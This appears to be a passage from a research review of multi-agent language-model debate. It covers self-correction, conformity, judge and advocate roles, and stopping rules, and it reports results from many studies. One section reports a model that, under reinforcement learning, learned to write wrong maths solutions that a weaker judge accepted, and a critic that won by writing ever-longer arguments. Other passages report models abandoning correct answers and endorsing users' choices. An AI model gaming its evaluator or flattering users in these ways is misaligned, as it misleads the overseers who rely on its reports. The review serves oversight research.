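Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment with teams of ten copies of a model shows what happens to correct answers during a longer exchange. Every copy answered once and then revised its answer twice. Before each revision, copies in the debate condition read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and brief reasoning. Copies in the self-correction condition read only their own previous answer, and those in the noise condition read reasoning about unrelated problems. The table gives accuracy after the last revision, for the team's vote and for the average copy.

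| Model and task | Vote: debate | Vote: self-correction | Vote: noise | Average copy: debate | Average copy: self-correction | Average copy: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 56.1% | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| Ministral-3-8B, maths | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 14.4% | 37.3% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 36.9% | 32.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exams | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 59.9% | 62.2% | 61.7% |
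| Ministral-3-8B, exams | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 59.0% | 63.5% | 61.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exams | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 43.8% | 42.4% | 39.8% |

Debating teams voted less accurately than self-correcting teams in all six rows, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. The average copy, however, was more accurate after debate than after self-correction in three of the six rows. Debate therefore sometimes helped the individual reviser while harming the group, because the copies became more alike and their errors no longer cancelled out. On maths, an average of 83.5% of Qwen's copies agreed on the team's answer after debate, compared with 73.0% after self-correction. Repeated rebuttal with a single reviser has no final vote, so the right-hand columns are more relevant to it.

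Ministral's maths results are the clearest case of correct answers being lost. The debating team's accuracy fell from 27.7% in the first round to 18.3% in the second, then recovered slightly to 20.7%, whereas self-correction improved every round. By the last round of debate, Ministral's copies abandoned 70.0% of correct answers and corrected 10.7% of wrong ones. Qwen's copies abandoned 6.9% of correct answers on maths and corrected 18.8% of wrong ones. They abandoned 6.2% of correct answers when revising alone, so reading their peers' answers accounted for very little of the loss.

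Some apparent losses occurred because replies were cut short. In an earlier version of the exam test, Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each reply to 350 tokens, and by the last round of debate 82.2% of Ministral's replies hit the limit before stating an answer. Debate scored 26.3 points below self-correction under that limit. With a 1,024-token limit, the gap was 3.3 points. Cut-off replies don't explain the collapse on maths, where fewer than 1% of replies were unreadable.

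To see whether the right answers had disappeared or had only been outvoted, Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated *oracle accuracy*, the share of problems on which at least one of the ten copies had the right answer. On maths, it changed as follows.

| Model | Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Debate | 39.7% | 66.3% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Self-correction | 39.7% | 70.0% | 70.3% |
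| Ministral-3-8B | Debate | 57.0% | 59.3% | 53.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Self-correction | 57.0% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Debate | 45.3% | 48.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Self-correction | 45.3% | 53.7% | 54.7% |

After the last round of debate, some Qwen and Ministral teams no longer had any member giving the right answer. Higher oracle accuracy doesn't always mean more knowledge, though, because ten copies that keep giving varied answers will include the right one more often partly by luck.

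Comparing the same maths problems across conditions avoids this difficulty. With Ministral, the self-correcting team was right and the debating team wrong on 33.3% of the problems, while the reverse was true on 5.7%. The figures were 5.6% and 3.4% for Qwen, and 6.7% and 5.0% for Llama. In 56 of the 100 cases that Ministral solved by self-correction but not by debate, most of the debating copies had started with the right answer.

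The copies' stated confidence did not reflect their loss of accuracy. After debating the maths problems, Ministral's copies stated an average confidence of 98.1% but were right 14.4% of the time. Self-correcting copies were almost equally confident, at 97.9%, but were right 37.3% of the time. For every model on both tasks, the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers was smaller after debate than after self-correction. Other debate experiments have also found unwarranted increases in confidence, so a reviser's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has overshot.

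Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran smaller checks on stronger models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.6% on maths with debate and 63.0% with self-correction, and none of its teams changed their answer in the last round. Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, was steadier and changed at most 6.1% of its answers in any round. On exam questions, it scored 90.0% after debate, 87.0% after self-correction and 86.0% with a vote over first answers. This was one run of 100 questions, but the result agrees with Vamosi and Forkert's debates between reasoning models, which corrected many more answers than they spoiled.

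### Who speaks first

The order in which models respond can change how much they revise their answers. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 personal disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. In simultaneous debates, each model gave a verdict before seeing the other's, and pairs that disagreed exchanged reasons for up to three further rounds. In round-robin debates, the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own. These disputes have no correct answers, so the experiment measured conformity, not accuracy.

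In simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of disputes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.6% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when GPT-4.1 answered after Claude, the two agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time, compared with 66.1% when they answered simultaneously. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed in only about 40% of first rounds.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model that separates the tendency to repeat one's own last verdict from the influence of verdicts that others have just given. The last two columns show how much each effect multiplies the odds of choosing a verdict.

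| Model | First verdicts changed in simultaneous debates | Own previous verdict | Each matching verdict earlier in the same round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.6–3.1% | 8.31 | 9.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.2–34.1% | 4.39 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3–41.2% | 2.76 | 5.21 |

A verdict that GPT-4.1 would normally choose 20% of the time becomes about 70% likely if another model has just given it in the same round (the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.3). Once GPT-4.1 has given its own verdict, however, it rarely changes it. Kumaran and colleagues found similar behavior in Gemma, which followed advice when its own answer was hidden and resisted it when its answer was visible.

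The pattern varies between models, so a rule about speaking order that suits one may not suit another. DeepSeek-V3.2 held on to its own verdicts about as firmly as GPT-4.1 did, but was less likely than usual to choose a verdict that another model had just given. Prompts changed how often models revised their verdicts, but not how flexible they were relative to one another. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to value agreement as much as correctness, all three changed their verdicts more often but did not reach agreement more often.

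For repeated rebuttal, this is a reason to collect the first probability before the reviser reads anything from the challenger. Otherwise that forecast may already include a large concession, and the later revisions will understate how far the reviser has moved.

### What might reduce overshoot

Kumaran and colleagues' experiment in effect tested whether hiding the reviser's earlier forecast would remedy stubbornness. Hiding it removed the unearned boost in confidence but exposed the full overreaction to opposing advice. Attributing the forecast to another model had the same effect on how often Gemma changed its answer, so neither method can be recommended against overshoot. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that presenting a model's answer as a user's input when asking for its confidence reduced overconfidence, which is the opposite problem.

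Telling a model to follow Bayes' rule does not seem to be enough to make it do so. In the simulated trials of *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models sharply lowered the probability of conviction when weak evidence followed strong evidence. A rational reviser would reach the same probability in either order. The models still departed from Bayes' rule when the prompt told them to apply it.

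Longer reasoning has the best test result, but within narrow limits. Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with maximum reasoning, and neither adopted a wrong answer in any conversation about a puzzle or a set of equations. In the earlier runs, Claude had done so in 19.2% of conversations about hard puzzles and GPT-5.6 Luna in 12.5%. Claude's rate fell partly because its longest attempts ran out of tokens and were excluded from the results. Among conversations completed in both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 percentage points. Longer reasoning helped less reliably when there was nothing to verify. Claude's rate of endorsing users' personal choices fell from 44.2% to 25.2%, but GPT-5.6 Luna still endorsed about 90% of them.

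A second pass without a rebuttal is a control for debate and could also replace it. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's main experiments, it produced better team votes than debate and used between a third and a half as many tokens. However, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) found that second answers were often less accurate than first ones.

Another option is to let the reviser overshoot and correct the number afterwards. If p is the first forecast and r the revised one, the corrected forecast is

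p + k(r − p).

A k of 1 keeps the revision, and a k of 0 discards it. On past questions with known outcomes y, the value that gives the best Brier score is

k = Σ(r − p)(y − p) / Σ(r − p)².

If k is below 1, the reviser would have scored better by moving less. In the example where opposing advice should have lowered 0.80 to 0.63 but lowered it to 0.37, k would be about 0.39. Calculating k measures excess movement without requiring the likelihood ratio of a rebuttal.

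None of these studies tested such a correction on rebuttals. But Kumaran and colleagues found that a statistical model fitted to Gemma's revisions on factual questions also predicted its revisions on maths questions, so the errors may be regular enough to correct. Their results also suggest using separate values of k for revisions towards and away from the first answer, because only opposing advice produced a large overshoot. Each value would probably need refitting for a new challenger, since a more persuasive one could produce larger revisions without offering better evidence.

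## Does it matter whether the reviser is an advocate, a peer or a judge?

The tram reviser could read the rebuttal about the missing safety certificate in any of three roles. As an *advocate*, it is instructed to defend the claim that the line will open on time. As a *peer*, it works with the challenger to find the best joint answer. As a *judge*, it considers the arguments on both sides without defending either.

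An advocate succeeds when whoever decides picks its side, so lowering its forecast is a concession even if the rebuttal is right. A judge succeeds when its verdict matches the outcome, which the Brier score measures. A peer told to "find the right answer together" is rewarded for accuracy, but one told to "reach a consensus" is rewarded for agreement, which either side can produce by giving in. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes how too much agreeableness leads debaters to abandon correct answers and judges to echo confident wording even when it contains serious errors. In most experiments, these rewards exist only as instructions in a prompt, and losing has no consequences for the model.

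An advocate is a poor source for the final probability. Debating models become overconfident about winning, and people who argue for a side start to believe it. *Self-Persuasion*, a study in the *American Economic Review*, found the second effect among experienced debaters who were randomly assigned sides at international competitions. Advocates can still be useful as challengers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found the pattern its title describes, so an assigned challenger's rebuttal gives some evidence of what the challenger believes.

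### Judges who have already answered

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges answered both before and after a debate, so they were also revisers. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement about a scientific or technological development, such as supersonic airliners, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended one statement each, in three turns of up to 100 words, and the judge answered again. In a one-sided baseline, a single copy argued for either the true or the false statement while the judge asked it questions. The study collected 507 human decisions in five conditions, two of which appear below.

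| What human judges heard | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposing advocates (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 20.7% | 4.3% | 58 to 68 |
| One advocate (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 20.0% | 22.5% | 57 to 73 |

About a fifth of the judges corrected a wrong answer, whether they heard one advocate or two. The second advocate helped by making judges less likely to abandon answers that were already right. Judges who heard only one side gained the most confidence but did not become more accurate.

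The improvement after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss. The group started below 50% partly because about half of its members held a false belief about the wider topic, which made the false statement more attractive. The experiment also had no condition in which people answered twice without reading anything in between.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found a similar contrast in a larger experiment on claims about COVID-19, with 448 debate sessions and 448 sessions of one-sided advice. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after one-sided advice. Their final confidence had a Brier score of 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after one-sided advice, which is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%.

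One way to measure how much a procedure rewards arguing for the truth is to compare how well an advocate does when it is right and when it is wrong. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls a version of this the *agent score difference*. In Rahman and colleagues' data, a lone advocate ended with the judge on its side 84% of the time when it was right and 63% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of 21 points. Adding an opposing advocate nearly doubled the difference to 40 points, with the right advocate winning 70% of the time and the wrong one 30%.

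When a lone advocate argued against a correct answer, the judges in Rahman and colleagues' study abandoned it 51% of the time. Repeated rebuttal with a single challenger could carry a similar risk, because it resembles one-sided advice unless the reviser makes the opposing case itself.

### Why good judges can lose accuracy

Carro and colleagues ran the same debates with language models as judges, and the results varied widely.

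| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | 0.068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell after one-sided advice, from 84.38% to 76.56% (p = 0.041). A second advocate had helped people keep their correct answers, but it did not help this model do so.

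Differences in starting accuracy may explain much of the contrast between people and models in the paper's title. The human judges corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers (35%) and abandoned 4 of their 38 right ones (11%). A judge that started at 85% accuracy and revised at those rates would gain about 5 percentage points from corrections and lose about 9 from abandoning right answers, ending near 81%. At these rates, debate raises a judge's accuracy if it starts below 77% and lowers it if it starts above that. GPT-5.2 must have been better than the human judges at telling which answers to change, but Claude Sonnet 4 need not have been much worse. The calculation assumes that judges who know more would revise at the same rates, which nobody has tested.

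### When a critic helps a judge

Early experiments gave debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after a debate between two humans who had read it, and 74% after hearing from only one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, also tested debate on maths, science and logic questions where the judge had the same information as the debaters. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro for the debaters and compared each judge's accuracy after debate with its accuracy when answering directly. GPT-3.5 improved (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, did worse after debate. On every task, judges were more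 accurate after debate than after hearing a single adviser, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so this baseline was weak.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such mixed results. One copy of a model proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, and another copy, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, without being assigned a side. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. In the baseline, the judge saw only the proposer's defense of its solution. The gains below are in macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions. The last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

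| Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain from critic | Checked, no critic | Checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0 points, depending on prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
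| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings that gained from debate, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge mostly summarised the arguments. Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the critic classifies solutions better than the judge does and the judge verifies the critic's claims. Since the two conditions were always met or missed together, we can't tell from this experiment whether one would be enough, and five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

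Criticism helped only when the critic was better than this particular judge. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them was not enough, since this was true of every debater, including those whose criticism didn't help.

The rule fits some of the 2024 results, such as those where Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, since the debaters were no more capable than the judge. But Kenton and colleagues assigned their debaters to sides, and Elasky and colleagues caution that their own test doesn't fully apply to debates of that kind. The rule is also consistent with Schneider and Schramm's forecasting experiment, in which copies of one model gained nothing from reading one another's output.

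In the pairings that gained, judges who read the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's own verdicts, so adopting those verdicts would have produced a similar gain. For forecasting, this suggests using past questions to check whether the challenger's own probabilities are better than the reviser's. If they are, using them directly takes less work than arguing about them. Using them doesn't work if nobody can trust the challenger to report honestly, which is the case AI oversight researchers have in mind.

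Further rounds did little to help these judges. In the pairings that gained, the judges' verdicts after the full debate matched their verdicts after the critic's first statement in 94% to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant difference between one round and three.

### The case against competition and consensus

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that both competitive and consensus-seeking debate reward something other than truth. In their model of competitive debate, an advocate's reward is the probability that the judge picks its side. If each advocate would be just as persuasive when wrong as when right, every message has a likelihood ratio of 1, and a rational judge ignores it. Neither advocate can then gain by sending different messages. This exchange is therefore an equilibrium,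 meaning that no party can do better by changing its behaviour alone, so the desire to win can't guarantee that the judge learns anything.

In consensus-seeking debate, the payoff is the probability that the debaters agree, so they have a reason to drop the points on which they differ. The judge then sees only the rest of the discussion. A rational judge can't do better with part of the discussion than with all of it, and does worse if a missing point would have changed its verdict.

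Chen and colleagues propose *collaborative debate* instead, which rewards each debater for the information it adds about the right answer. They prove that a judge does at least as well with collaborative debate as with consensus-seeking debate, and at least as well with consensus-seeking debate as with competitive debate. But this ranking comes partly from their definitions, because they evaluate competitive debate at its worst equilibrium and the other two at their best. Nobody can give this reward when the right answer is unknown, so in practice collaborative debate is a prompt that asks debaters to supply missing evidence and acknowledge good points.

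They tested how well the three versions found errors in GPT-4's responses. The table shows F2 scores, which penalise a missed error more than a false alarm, averaged over ten runs. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair | Better model alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
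| GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Competitive debate did worst by a wide margin, while consensus-seeking debate did about as well as the better model in three of the four pairs. The F2 score exaggerates the gap because it penalizes missed errors more than false alarms. If half the responses contained an error, a judge that called every response faulty would score 83. Competitive debate gives each response a defender, and its judges missed many more errors. In a single run with the first pair, it scored 26 points below GPT-4o-mini alone on F2, but 15 points below on F1, which gives less weight to missed errors. Consensus-seeking debate also checked quotations and asked debaters to look for flaws in their own claims, so its lead may not come from incentives alone.

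Longer exchanges made competitive debate less accurate. On school maths, two small models in competitive debate were right 88.4% of the time with four model calls, 47.4% with eight and 56.4% with sixteen. Accuracy in collaborative debate stayed at about 90%.

In the human experiments, people's answers improved after they heard two advocates, so competition doesn't always lead to uninformative messages. Chen and colleagues accept this and present their result as a worst case.

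In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on maths problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When the model also trained as a critic competing for the same reward, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers instead of the judge.

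Competition improved accuracy only after the researchers limited the critic's length. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments even when they were wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain itself. A word limit on the challenger would be an easy precaution in repeated rebuttal too.

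### Peers who can change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct comparison of advocates with peers. It used 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and exactly one was right. The models either defended their first answers for five turns or looked together for the source of their disagreement and were allowed to switch answers. A weaker model then gave the final answer. It was right 49.2% of the time after debate, 57.0% after reading each model's arguments separately and 62.1% after collaboration. Always trusting the better model of the pair would have been right 64.6% of the time.

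The judge had little influence after the models collaborated. The models nearly always agreed, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, adopted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. With stronger judges, collaboration lost its advantage over debate, which scored about 3 points higher.

Collaboration worked well for only one of the two pairs. GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 reached 67.6% together, above the 64.9% for Kimi alone, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 56.5%, far below the 64.4% for Claude alone. Jiang and colleagues counted how often each model kept its answer or adopted the other's at each turn, and these counts may explain the difference.

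| Model | Switched away from a right answer | Switched away from a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always switched, regardless of whether it had been right. Claude was only slightly more selective. Kimi gave up wrong answers almost twice as often as right ones. Letting a model change its answer helps only if the model can tell when it should. The comparison in this table is an easy way to test a reviser before relying on it.

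Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Sonnet 4 judge a debate separately and then discuss it in groups of three. They gave each copy a true or false belief about the topic in its prompt. Copies in the minority changed their answers 25.1% of the time when the panel could remain divided and 53.8% when it had to agree. Requiring agreement lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), which supports Chen and colleagues' criticism of consensus as a goal.

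Among copies of one model, a correct minority gave way more often than an incorrect one. In panels of different models, which did not have to agree, an incorrect minority gave way more often.

| Panel | Right minority gave way | Wrong minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, varied models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
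| Seven judges, varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among the copies, minorities that were right gave way more often than minorities that were wrong, even though they were more confident. The evidence for this asymmetry is weak, because it was not significant in a regression that controlled for confidence (p = 0.22). The reversal is clear only for panels of seven (p < 0.001, compared with p = 0.21 for panels of three). Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in the varied panels of seven, while accuracy fell slightly in panels of seven copies. The judges in the varied panels also had different demographic personas, so the benefit may have come from the models, the personas or both.

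## When to stop: convergence criteria and what they detect

Many debate programs stop when the participants agree, although requiring agreement made Carro and colleagues' panels less accurate. Others stop after a set number of rounds or when the answers settle. The stopping rule can change a forecast as much as the rebuttals do. Suppose the tram exchange runs for up to six rounds. The third rebuttal reports a shortage of trained drivers, and the fourth is so weak that the reviser takes back part of its concession.

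| Probability of opening by 30 June | First | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviser | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Challenger | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Four simple rules would end this exchange at four different points.

| Rule | Stops after round | Final forecast | Brier, line is late | Brier, line opens on time |
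|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round only | 1 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Reviser changes by at most 0.05 | 2 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Reviser and challenger within 0.05 | 3 | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Reviser changes by at most 0.05 twice running | 6 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The choice of rule changes the final forecast by up to 0.26, more than any single rebuttal did. Stopping at agreement gives the best score if the line opens late and the worst if it opens on time. None of the four rules uses information about outcomes, so we can't tell from this one exchange which is best.

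### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest rule is to stop after a set number of rounds. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, every model gives one initial answer and two revisions. This rule detects nothing about the exchange, so an easy question gets as many rounds as a hard one, and the exchange ends even if the reviser is still changing its forecast.

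With a fixed number of rounds, the experimenter knows in advance how much computation the experiment will need and scores every question at the same point, which keeps the comparison between first and last forecasts fair. Because accuracy can fall in later rounds, the experimenter can also choose the number by checking which round scored best on past questions.

### Unanimity

Under a unanimity rule, a debate stops when all the models give the same answer. If that hasn't happened after a maximum number of rounds, the program usually takes a majority vote. The equivalent rule for a reviser and a challenger stops the exchange when their probabilities are within some tolerance of each other. If the challenger must always oppose the reviser, the two never agree, and the exchange runs for the maximum number of rounds.

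Unanimous answers are much more reliable in some subjects than in others. *From Debate to Decision* used ten-option exam questions in eight subjects. When three different models agreed before the last round, they were right 94.9% of the time in maths but only 67.9% in law. Of 4,158 debates, including those in which the models agreed from the start, 586 (14.1%) ended in a unanimous wrong answer.

Models can also come to agree because they have stopped mentioning the facts that divided them. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having GPT-5 break 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories into short facts and mark as critical those whose omission could change a reader's judgement. Each model in a discussion received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. After each of three rounds, another model checked which facts still appeared in any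 discussing model's messages.

Before the discussion, the messages together contained nearly all the critical facts. By the third round, between 21.7% and 72.4% of them had disappeared from every message, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whom. Most of the loss came from interaction. On the news stories, copies of GPT-4.1 lost 67.8% of the critical facts when they all read one another's messages, and 19.2% when they wrote three rounds without reading any. Their positions became steadily more alike as the facts disappeared.

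A model may leave out a fact because everyone has accepted it, so an omission doesn't necessarily mean the fact was forgotten. Wan and colleagues therefore tested dilemmas with a clear answer that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After discussion, the group got nearly one in five wrong. This figure probably overstates the harm, because the single model might also have got some of them wrong on a second attempt.

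Telling the models to be stubborn kept their positions apart but made little difference to how many facts they retained. Continued disagreement is therefore not a sign that the models are still using the evidence.

In the tram exchange, both models might settle on "new lines are often late, but the work is going well" once neither mentions the missing safety certificate. A rule that stops when the models agree would end the exchange there. An easy precaution would be to keep a list of facts outside the conversation and show it to the reviser before the last revision. Wan and colleagues suggest a shared record of this kind but did not test one.

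### A change smaller than a tolerance

A tolerance rule stops the exchange when the reviser's probability changes by less than a set amount, such as 0.05. It detects that the probability is stable, but not whether the next rebuttal would contain new information. In the invented exchange, it stopped one round before the news about the drivers. Even ideal reasoners can repeat the same probabilities for a long time before they agree.

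The same tolerance in probability allows larger relative changes in the odds near 0 and 1. A move from 0.50 to 0.54 multiplies the odds by 1.2, while a move from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies them by 5.2. Measuring changes in log-odds avoids this problem.

Random variation can also make a stable forecast look unsettled. Suppose a model's stated probability varies around a fixed value with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, two successive forecasts will differ by more than 0.05 about half the time. Requiring two small changes in a row makes a premature stop less likely, but with this much noise it can also prolong an exchange that has already settled.

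In *Sci-Mind* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one language model proposes a mathematical model of a real-world problem, and another criticises it for not fitting the available data. A moderator combines a score for theoretical soundness with a score for practicality. The debate ends when the combined score has changed by less than a set tolerance and both separate scores are above a minimum. If the debate hasn't ended after six rounds, the program takes the highest-scoring proposal.

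Across 111 problems, debates took an average of 3.6 rounds with DeepSeek-R1 and 4.8 with Qwen-2.5-72B. The minimum standard prevents the system from stopping at an elegant proposal that can't work. With GPT-4o, the average first proposal scored 0.82 for theory and 0.41 for practicality. A forecasting exchange has no such check, because nobody can grade a probability of 0.60 before the event. A moderator could grade the reasoning behind it, but that would help only if higher grades were associated with more accurate forecasts.

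### A stable distribution across many questions

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, look for stability across a whole set of questions. Seven copies of a model each answer a question, such as which of two chatbot replies is better, then read one another's answers and answer again. After each round, the researchers count how many of the seven are right on each question.

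After every round, Hu and colleagues fit a mixture of two *Beta-Binomial* distributions to these counts, to allow for two patterns of behaviour among the judges. Each distribution draws a chance of being right for each question from a Beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, then treats the seven judgements as independent draws with that chance.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic*, D, measures how much the mixture has changed since the previous round. For every x between 0 and 1, it compares the two rounds' shares of questions on which the judges' chance of being right is at most x. D is the largest difference at any single x. If the share at x = 0.5 was 40% after one round and 37% after the next, D is at least 0.03.

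The debate stops when D has been below 0.05 for two rounds in a row, because D can rise again after a single low value. For Gemini 2.0 Flash on one benchmark, D fell below 0.05 by the third round, rose again, and did not settle until the sixth.

This rule ended debates after two to eight rounds, and accuracy was at most about one point lower than after ten. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule took four to eight rounds on each of the six benchmarks, but was at most 0.6 points more accurate than a fixed three-round debate.

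The rule can't end an exchange about the tram line, because using it requires knowing which judgements are correct and it stops every question at the same round. It can also miss large changes, since D would be zero if as many questions went from seven right judges to none as from none to seven. By the second round, most questions in one of the benchmarks had either seven right judges or none, so a stable distribution is little evidence of whether the debate was useful. Someone with the correct answers could skip the statistic and find the round with the highest accuracy.

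### Wald's sequential test

Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from the 1940s, collects evidence until it strongly favours one of two hypotheses. Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, applied it to debate. After each round, a judge model reads the latest positions and gives a score s between 0 and 1 for how far they have converged. Two curves describe how likely each score is, f₁ for debates that have converged and f₀ for debates that haven't. The program adds up

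Λ = Σ log[f₁(s) / f₀(s)],

which is the total weight of evidence for convergence. It declares consensus if Λ reaches log((1 − β)/α) and declares that there is no consensus if Λ falls to log(β/(1 − α)). Here α is the accepted chance of declaring consensus wrongly, and β is the accepted chance of missing it. With both at 5%, the limits are +2.94 and −2.94, which correspond to evidence of 19 to 1 in either direction. If Λ reaches neither limit within eight rounds, the program stops anyway and marks the answer as a best effort.

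With one pair of curves from the paper, a single score of 0.85 adds 4.71, which is enough to reach the limit and end the debate. A score of 0.65 adds 1.50, so reaching the limit takes two such scores.

With these curves, Morandi reports an average of 2.38 rounds and a correct verdict on convergence in 98.3% of cases. Both figures come from a simulation that drew random scores from the curves, without any language models. Morandi searched for curves that would produce roughly the planned number of rounds, so the average does not predict how many rounds real debates would take.

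The simulated error rates were 1.5% and 1.7%, well below the 5% limits. They rose to 6.5% and 7.2% when Morandi made successive scores strongly correlated. Some correlation is likely in practice, because the models in a debate have already read one another's responses.

In the same simulation, a rule that stopped when the score changed by at most 0.05 took 5.14 rounds and did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about real tolerance rules, because the simulated scores were independent draws. Two similar scores in a row therefore gave almost no information about which curve had produced them.

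Morandi also ran real debates among GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude as the judge. This time Morandi fitted one curve to debates that ended in right answers and the other to debates that ended in wrong answers, using 40 labelled questions for each task.

| Questions | Method | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | Vote over first answers | 99.0% | 1 | 3 |
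| School maths | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5 | 15 |
| School maths | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| Exam questions | Vote over first answers | 94.4% | 1 | 3 |
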